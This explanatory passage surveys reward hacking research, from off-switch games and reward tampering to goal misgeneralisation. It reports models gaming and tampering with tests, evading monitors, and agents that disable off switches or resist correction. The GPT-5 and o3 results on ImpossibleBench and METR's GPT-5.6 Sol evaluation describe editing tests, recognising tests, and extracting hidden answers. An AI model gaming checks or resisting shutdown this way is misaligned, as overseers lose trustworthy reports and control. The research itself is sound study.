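| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, which vary with the terrain | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
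| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier may mistake lava for a target |

In the first two conditions, robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava and the misleading squares, unlike robots that took the reward literally. The results with raw observations were similar, even though the robot had no indicator for lava. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A map usually contains several squares of lava, so the classifier is fairly likely to misclassify at least one as a target. Its output also makes it harder for the robot to tell where the reward is unreliable.

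Like penalties for uncertainty in a world model, this caution can make the robot miss good things. If the lava square in the example had really been worth +10, the detour would have lowered the robot's score by 12 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will work better than avoidance alone. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward. If the robot described each terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what Alice wants. A safe objective may also need a great deal of information that the designer never supplied, and inference cannot recover it.

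Another weakness is the assumption that the stated reward worked well in training. If the designer of the vacuum cleaner wrote M1 for a robot that could already dump dirt, and never checked what the robot did, the agent would reason that M1 leads to dumping in the training environment. It would then take M1 as evidence that the designer approves of dumping.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design relies on a single observation from before the agent starts work. In an assistance game, the agent goes on learning from a person as they act together. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game by:

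- a set of states, with separate sets of actions for a human and a robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences, and that only the human observes;
- a shared prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

The robot does not adopt the human's desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee without wanting any itself.

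Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human may do better by teaching the robot. In one example, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot with a uniform prior would then infer that θ is above one half, about 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, bringing the joint total to 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each to signal a weak preference, and the robot understands this, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

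Finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent problem with hidden information, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This is much easier to solve than a general game of its kind, but still difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits because picking an ingredient would mislead the robot. It describes the high-dimensional real world as still far out of reach.

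### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to examine when uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can take the action immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

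Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it is harmful.
- Deferring to a human who errs one time in ten is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

So the robot defers, and it would do so for any error rate below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

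Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The reason is the same as for the value of information in decision theory, since the human's decision tells the robot whether the action is good. A switch that lightning might trip has no such value. If the chance of a strike were one half, waiting would be worth half of −2, which is worse than switching off.

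The next table varies the probability that the action is worth +10.

| Probability of +10 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible human, the robot defers only if the probability of +10 is between about 18 and 95 per cent. If it is certain of +10, it acts, because acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 9. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

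If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U.

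In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. The loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

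### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch result depends on what the robot believes about the human's preferences and rationality. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that learns a human's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey them. If the robot's model is correct and the human is not perfectly rational, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

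This can go badly if the prior excludes the true objective. Suppose a cleaning robot considers only time and electricity, and is sure that its owner wants to save both. The owner orders a quiet programme that takes longer and uses more electricity. No weights on time and electricity make this order the best choice, so the robot never follows it. In simulations with ten actions, robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, and still learned to act well.

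Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test for missing features. A robot that picks the preferences under which its orders were most probable can usually find preferences that fit one order, so it should agree with almost any single order it has just received. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it agrees with each new one. If it doesn't nearly always agree, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

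The robot may also have the wrong model of the human. If it picks the most probable preferences, a wrong assumption about how often the human makes mistakes doesn't change which action looks best, because it only rescales the estimated preferences. A fully Bayesian robot lacks this protection. But people's mistakes are not just random noise. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) regard all the standard models of how behaviour reflects preferences as too simple. They derive conditions for how far people's behaviour may depart from each model before a robot draws the wrong conclusions about the reward.

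Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that ignores its off switch because of a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which gives an outcome of −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

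An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot treats the instruction to shut down only as evidence about θ, because no value of θ gives it a reason to stop. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 1 from each of the nine correct robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

Even hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because correctly programmed robots would then shut down too. Programmers could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot would have expected to receive by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if it slightly increases it.

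Carey concludes that an emergency switch should depend on one small, verified component rather than on a correct prior and reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds despite this objection, but it protects people only from errors that the robot considers possible. An uncertain agent can also have a hard-coded switch, though the agent will then obey mistaken commands to stop as well as sensible ones.

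The robot also defers less as it becomes more certain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether this is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. The answer depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. In the off-switch table, a robot that is 95 per cent sure of +10 acts instead of deferring, for an expected gain of 0.05 points. If the true probability is 60 per cent, acting instead has an expected loss of 6.6 points. If the robot is only 60 per cent sure but the action is certain to be good, it loses just 1 point by deferring. With these numbers, at least, it is better to err towards deference.

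### Preserving other options

An agent can also act cautiously without trying to identify the intended measure, as a quantilizer does by staying close to a trusted base. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve under other rewards. If an action greatly reduces what the agent could achieve under many different rewards, it probably does the same under the intended one.

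The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 100, 80 and 60 under three auxiliary rewards. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay for good, changes these to 70, 80 and 30. The changes add up to 60, a quarter of the original total of 240, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.17. If walking round the crate changes only one value, by 1, the penalty is about 0.003.

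The penalty covers gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent about to be shut down could escape without penalty, because escaping would be a gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent might trap a crate, bump into a person or disable its own off switch on the way to its goal. They normally used 30 auxiliary rewards, chosen at random in each trial, but five were enough to make the agent cautious.

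However, the version that learned without a model disabled the off switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 under an auxiliary reward that gives 1 per step. Disabling the switch immediately secures all 250, but an agent that waits one step can still disable it and get 249. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1 instead of 250. Turner and colleagues address this by using a model to compare the results of several steps of inaction.

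The method limits side effects, but it doesn't correct the stated measure. In the vacuum world, one Suck undoes one Dump, so dumping barely changes what the agent can achieve later. With a long horizon and a λ of this size, an agent that maximises M1 would probably keep dumping.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some recent work reduces the influence of rewards the agent has reason to doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

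J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average value predicted by several estimators, σ_m is the disagreement among them, and σ_h is the disagreement among people who rate the reward. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. If all three are 1, an action with an estimated value of 10 and disagreements of 1 and 2 scores 2.5. An action worth 5 with disagreements of 0.1 each scores about 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

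In a ten-by-ten grid with deceptive rewards, the agent visited the traps 274 times with the new method and 4,289.5 times with a standard learning algorithm, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. But its average reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with 165.87. Singha attributes this to avoiding the traps, but the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 leaves it unclear how often the agent reached it. The raters were simulated. Another table in the paper gives very different counts for a grid of the same size, with 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for the new method.

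The formula can also misrank actions when their values are negative. Dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, so the agent would prefer a doubtful action worth −10 to a certain one worth −6. Even with positive values, the discount, like penalties for model uncertainty, misses any mistake that all the estimators and raters share.

### Repairing a reward with feedback

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the stated reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward and ask someone to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They then adjust the correction to fit all the comparisons so far.

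More than one change to the reward can fit the same comparison. If someone prefers the vacuum cleaner that cleans and stops to the one that dumps, the correction could raise the first one's score or lower the second's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the score of the rejected behaviour and leaving the reward alone where it already agrees with the person. They give both choices less weight over time, in case the choices are wrong. Under M1, taking 1.5 points off for each Dump lowers the dumping agent's score from 5 to −2.5, below the 2 points for cleaning and stopping. The repaired reward still doesn't penalise needless driving, so fixing that requires another comparison.

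They tested the repair method on four tasks known to produce reward hacking, including the motorway task in which cars block the slip road. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. In three tasks, the repair method did significantly better than every alternative in at least one round, and in the motorway task it matched the best of them. After the first round, no alternative beat it in any task. The results average only three training runs, and the comparisons came from a simulated person who judged whole runs by the true reward. A real person would find it hard to judge a run in the insulin task, which has 5,760 steps.

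Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a new round of repair leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person's comparisons contain no errors and that the repaired reward fits all of them. Further optimisation of the repaired reward could still make the policy worse. This eventually happened in the insulin task, though longer training gave equal or better results in the motorway and pandemic tasks.

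## Agents trained on the measure

An assistance game or a quantilizer requires a designer who can write the agent's objective into its program, but nobody writes a large neural network's program by hand. Developers choose a measure, and a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the network's parameters until its behaviour scores well. Training therefore produces one of the many programs that would have scored well. That program need not contain the measure, any more than the square-root calculator did, so we can know exactly which reward the developers used without knowing what the agent will do in a new situation.

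### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose a vacuum cleaner stands on a clean floor with two steps left. It can either dump dirt and suck it up again, or do nothing. Its program contains one adjustable number, θ, and it dumps with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each attempt, a simple training method called REINFORCE changes θ by

α × G × (d/dθ) log π(a).

Here a is the choice the agent made, π(a) is the probability it gave that choice, G is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the change. The derivative is 1 − p if the agent dumped and −p if it did nothing.

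Under M1 (dirty squares sucked clean), dumping returns 1 and doing nothing returns 0. Let p start at 0.1 and let α be 1. Each time the agent does nothing, θ stays the same. The first time it dumps, p rises to 0.21, and after three more dumps it is 0.64. M1 affects the agent only by changing θ, the one number the program stores, so if the designer now switches off the reward, the agent will go on dumping with the same probability.

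The result also depends on what the agent happens to try. If p had started at one in a million, the agent would dump about once in a million visits to this situation, and until then M1 would have no effect on θ. Training may therefore never produce the policy that is best under the stated reward. With M1 this would be lucky, because that policy involves dumping. Under M2 (clean squares minus moves), dumping returns 3 and doing nothing returns 4. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from G. This makes below-average choices rarer, so training on M2 would gradually eliminate dumping.

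In a neural network, one update changes many numbers, and each of them affects behaviour in many situations. So rewarding an action in one situation can change what the agent does in others, including some that never came up in training. The rewards alone do not determine those changes.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't teach an agent to want reward, although people often describe it that way. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. His essay covers policy-gradient methods like the one above, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world.

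In one example, an AI puts rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Computations about the button were not involved, so the reward doesn't strengthen them. The AI may later find out what the button does and consider pressing it. But an AI that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and the AI would end up leaving rubbish on the floor.

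Turner argues that training need not produce agents that pursue reward, even though it keeps whatever earns the most reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

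Another reply appeals to theorems that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value estimate for every state and repeatedly passes it back to neighbouring states, until a large reward in a distant state affects what the agent does now. Turner objects that the conditions of these theorems don't hold for real agents. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent leaves some actions untried, and training cannot reinforce those.

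He has reservations about this view, because he thinks some people do value reward for its own sake and expects intelligent trained agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in it. An agent that presses the button by chance early in training becomes more likely to press it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. He had also not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap, because such a model has probably been trained on text about reinforcement learning. It may therefore be able to reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reward could then strengthen that reasoning.

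The argument also does not cover agents that plan. A utility-based agent whose utility function is its predicted reward pursues reward by design. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward, but he knows of no real training method that produces anything close to it.

His point about red objects also supports the other side. If an agent that seeks reward earns as much in training as one that cares about rubbish, training doesn't select against the reward-seeker. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from this observation. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward, others that they will have a mixture of context-dependent habits, and others that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction rests partly on the claim that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement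 learning favours. The post, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "motivation" loosely. An AI has a reward-seeking motivation if it favours actions that it believes will lead to high reward. This describes only how its inputs relate to its outputs, not the mechanism inside.

A coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes illustrates the problem. It might have any of three aims:

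| Situation | Aims to meet the specification | Aims to pass the tests | Aims for a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests agree with the specification | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| One test contradicts the specification | Fails that test | Writes code that passes it | Writes code that passes it |
| The agent can overwrite the recorded reward | Leaves the record alone | Leaves the record alone | Overwrites it |

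If every test in training is right, all three agents earn the same reward. If some tests are wrong, the agent that follows the specification earns less than the other two. Those two earn different rewards only if training includes a chance to overwrite the record.

When several motivations earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but adds that the same two properties make a variety of similar goals plausible. Turner puts more weight on which computations the agent develops first. Neither consideration seems strong enough to show which motivation an agent will learn without experiments.

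### Learned objectives

The trained network may itself be an optimiser, which searches among options for one that scores well on some internal objective. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses this case and divides the safety problem into outer alignment, which concerns the training process, and inner alignment, which concerns the learned model. Writing M1 instead of M2 is a failure of outer alignment. If the developers train a network on M2 and it learns to search for plans that do well by some other standard, inner alignment has failed.

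However, a network can learn the wrong goal without learning to search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between the two. An agent that simply tends to move right can end up in the wrong place in a new environment. Conversely, a learned optimiser could have the correct objective and still achieve it by means that nobody wants.

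Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. If the agent loses its skills, the failure is one of capability generalisation. For example, a vacuum cleaner that memorised "Suck, Right, Suck, then stop" scores 17 under M2 when it starts on A. If it starts on B, it bumps into the wall, never reaches A and scores 9. This is a failure of capability generalisation because the vacuum cleaner isn't competently pursuing anything.

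An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly even on the reward its developers used in training. By contrast, the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt has a misspecified reward, and it earns the maximum under the stated measure while doing badly by the intended one.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, the agent reached the coin competently.

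When the agent was then tested on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, and it generally ignored the coin. In training, moving right had always led to the coin, so an agent that aimed to move right earned the same reward as one that aimed for the coin. Moving right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often. This might mean it had a slight tendency to seek the coin. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, discusses a 3.63 per cent advantage in its own standard agent and considers it plausible that the agent had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

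When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with different ranges of coin positions. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* instead let the agent keep learning on the test levels, without any information about rewards there, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal.

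A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese within larger and larger regions around the corner. As the region grew, the agent found cheese elsewhere more often, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun results also complicate the idea that an agent has a single learned goal. The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return from each state. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and over 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. To compare the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall.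 If the actor had aimed for the states with the highest estimates, the agent would have stopped there or come back, but it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

In another maze, an agent received a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with seeking yellow things and with seeking lines, so only the designer's intention makes one of them wrong.

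A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys.

To make "appears to pursue" more precise, they compare two explanations of a policy's path: that the policy is an agent trying to achieve some goal, or that it is a device that responds to each observation in a fixed or random way. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that wandered until it came across a memorised route. The calculation requires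 a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### What language models learn from reward hacking

Researchers don't yet know what else language models learn when training rewards them for exploiting faulty tests. The models might learn only a few tricks about tests, or something more general, such as disregard for what people ask. In their survey, Wang and colleagues favour the second view. They argue that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into deception and other misbehaviour that persists after later safety training.

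In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learned reward hacking generalises, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has since examined the question in its own training runs. Its models' scores on tests of misalignment clearly rose when they began to hack their rewards, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This is a correlation between runs, but the timing of the rise makes it more persuasive.

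The paper also tested inoculation prompting, which adds instructions during training that present the hacks as aligned behaviour. Models trained this way also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never hacked. Exploiting a test may reinforce disobedience only when it goes against someone's wishes. Whatever the reason, the result supports part of Turner's argument, because developers rewarded similar behaviour in both cases and the wider effects depended on the context in which the model produced it.

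The researchers then tried to achieve the same effect by training the model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief significantly more often than the original model, even in debates and under adversarial prompts, and it rated its own hacks more favourably. But the belief did not prevent the broader misalignment. A model's statements about its behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how training will change it.

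### Tampering with the score

So far, the agents have not interfered with the scoring process. But a machine or person has to compute every score, and a capable agent may be able to influence that machine or person.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering from gaming a flawed measure. The dumping vacuum cleaner games M1, since the counter correctly records every dirty square the vacuum cleaner cleans. If it instead wrote a million into the counter, it would be tampering with the reward function. Influencing the feedback that trains a reward function also counts as tampering with that function. The agent could also tamper with the function's input, such as by taping a picture of a clean floor over the dirt sensor. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, and the paper describes input tampering as one variety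 of gaming.

Some of their examples are real. Certain sequences of moves in some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentive in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent corrects the function if it visits the user. It can also step on two special squares, which switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent maximises

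R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + … ,

where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. The agent's actions can change both. The best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and then collect everything.

One solution is for the agent to judge the future by its current reward function. At step k it replaces every later Θₜ with Θₖ, so rewriting the function no longer makes a plan look better. The agent may still try to prevent changes to the function because it anticipates that a new one would change its later actions. In the other solutions, the agent learns the intended reward from the user, as in an assistance game, or works out what the reward function would have become under a safe policy.

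| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes to it | Leaves the special squares alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
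| Uses the reward function that would have resulted from a safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent has no incentive to falsify its reward, but it resists correction of mistakes in its reward function. A designer who cares more about protecting the function from accidents than about being able to change it may not consider this a defect. The third agent accepts corrections because it chooses each action as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions.

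These conclusions depend on assumptions that could easily fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that learns from the user may also seek more information than the user wants to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result. If the agent has the wrong model of how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward, it may ignore a valid correction, which was Carey's objection to assistance games.

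Tampering with the input needs other remedies. In a second grid world, the agent can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens and earn reward for seeing them. In principle, a reward function with access to the whole history of actions and observations could give reward only to an agent that followed the right policy, but a designer who could write that function might as well program the policy directly. It is more practical to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, because an agent that has just stuck a fake diamond on its lens can know that it is fake.

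Rewards based on an agent's beliefs avoid the self-delusion Russell and Norvig warned about if the agent forms those beliefs by learning to predict observations and has no incentive to interfere with that learning. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets.

Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis concerns only outer alignment. They show which objectives give an agent no reason to tamper, but a network trained on one of these objectives may learn to pursue something else. If Turner is right that most trained agents won't maximise the reward they receive, the danger in the top row of the table is smaller than it looks. The safer designs in the other rows are then also less certain to behave as intended, because agents trained on those objectives may not pursue them either.

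### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking in language models by what the model exploits. A model may exploit surface features that evaluators like, such as length or flattery, or invent reasoning to accompany a correct answer. It may also exploit a judge's blind spots, or alter the tests, tools and logs that people use to check its work. Wang and colleagues expect models to move towards the last two as capability and optimisation pressure increase.

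In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) describe an evaluation in which OpenAI's model o3 altered the scoring process, replacing the time function to trick the scoring software. To measure how often models cheat, they changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. Any solution that passes these tests must therefore violate the specification.

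For example, one task is to write a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k equal to 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. In the "one-off" version of each task, a single expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two expected values contradict each other, so no ordinary program can satisfy both.

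Each version had 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed altered tests that either the original solution or an unchanged program could pass. The models could read and edit the test files, but their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. They usually had several attempts, with feedback after each.

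| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions, with an option to flag the task and end the run | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
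| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |

The models cheated in four main ways. Some edited the tests. Some wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass. Others wrote code that counted how often the test called a function, to give different answers to the same input. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any string, so that it matched two different expected values. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, editing a test is tampering, while recognising one is gaming. GPT-5's object is harder to classify, because it does not edit the test file but changes what the test's comparison does.

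More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models were also more likely to cheat on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model needs more time to understand a hard task, even to cheat on it.

The changes in the table are hard to reconcile with a model that tries to pass tests above all else. A few sentences in the prompt cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92 to 1 per cent. On SWE-bench, an option to give up and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. But a reward-seeker might also change its behaviour if it took the new instructions as a clue to what the grader would reward. The benchmark measures what models do when the tests and the specification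 conflict, and several motivations could explain the same rate.

The rates also don't show how often models cheat in everyday programming, where most tasks have an honest solution. The models are from 2025, so the ranking is more out of date than the method.

Developers can reduce the opportunities to cheat. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped models from editing them, but did not prevent other ways of cheating. Allowing several attempts raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

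Language models that monitored the transcripts for cheating caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the specification and justified it as preserving backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

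METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

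The estimate depends on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

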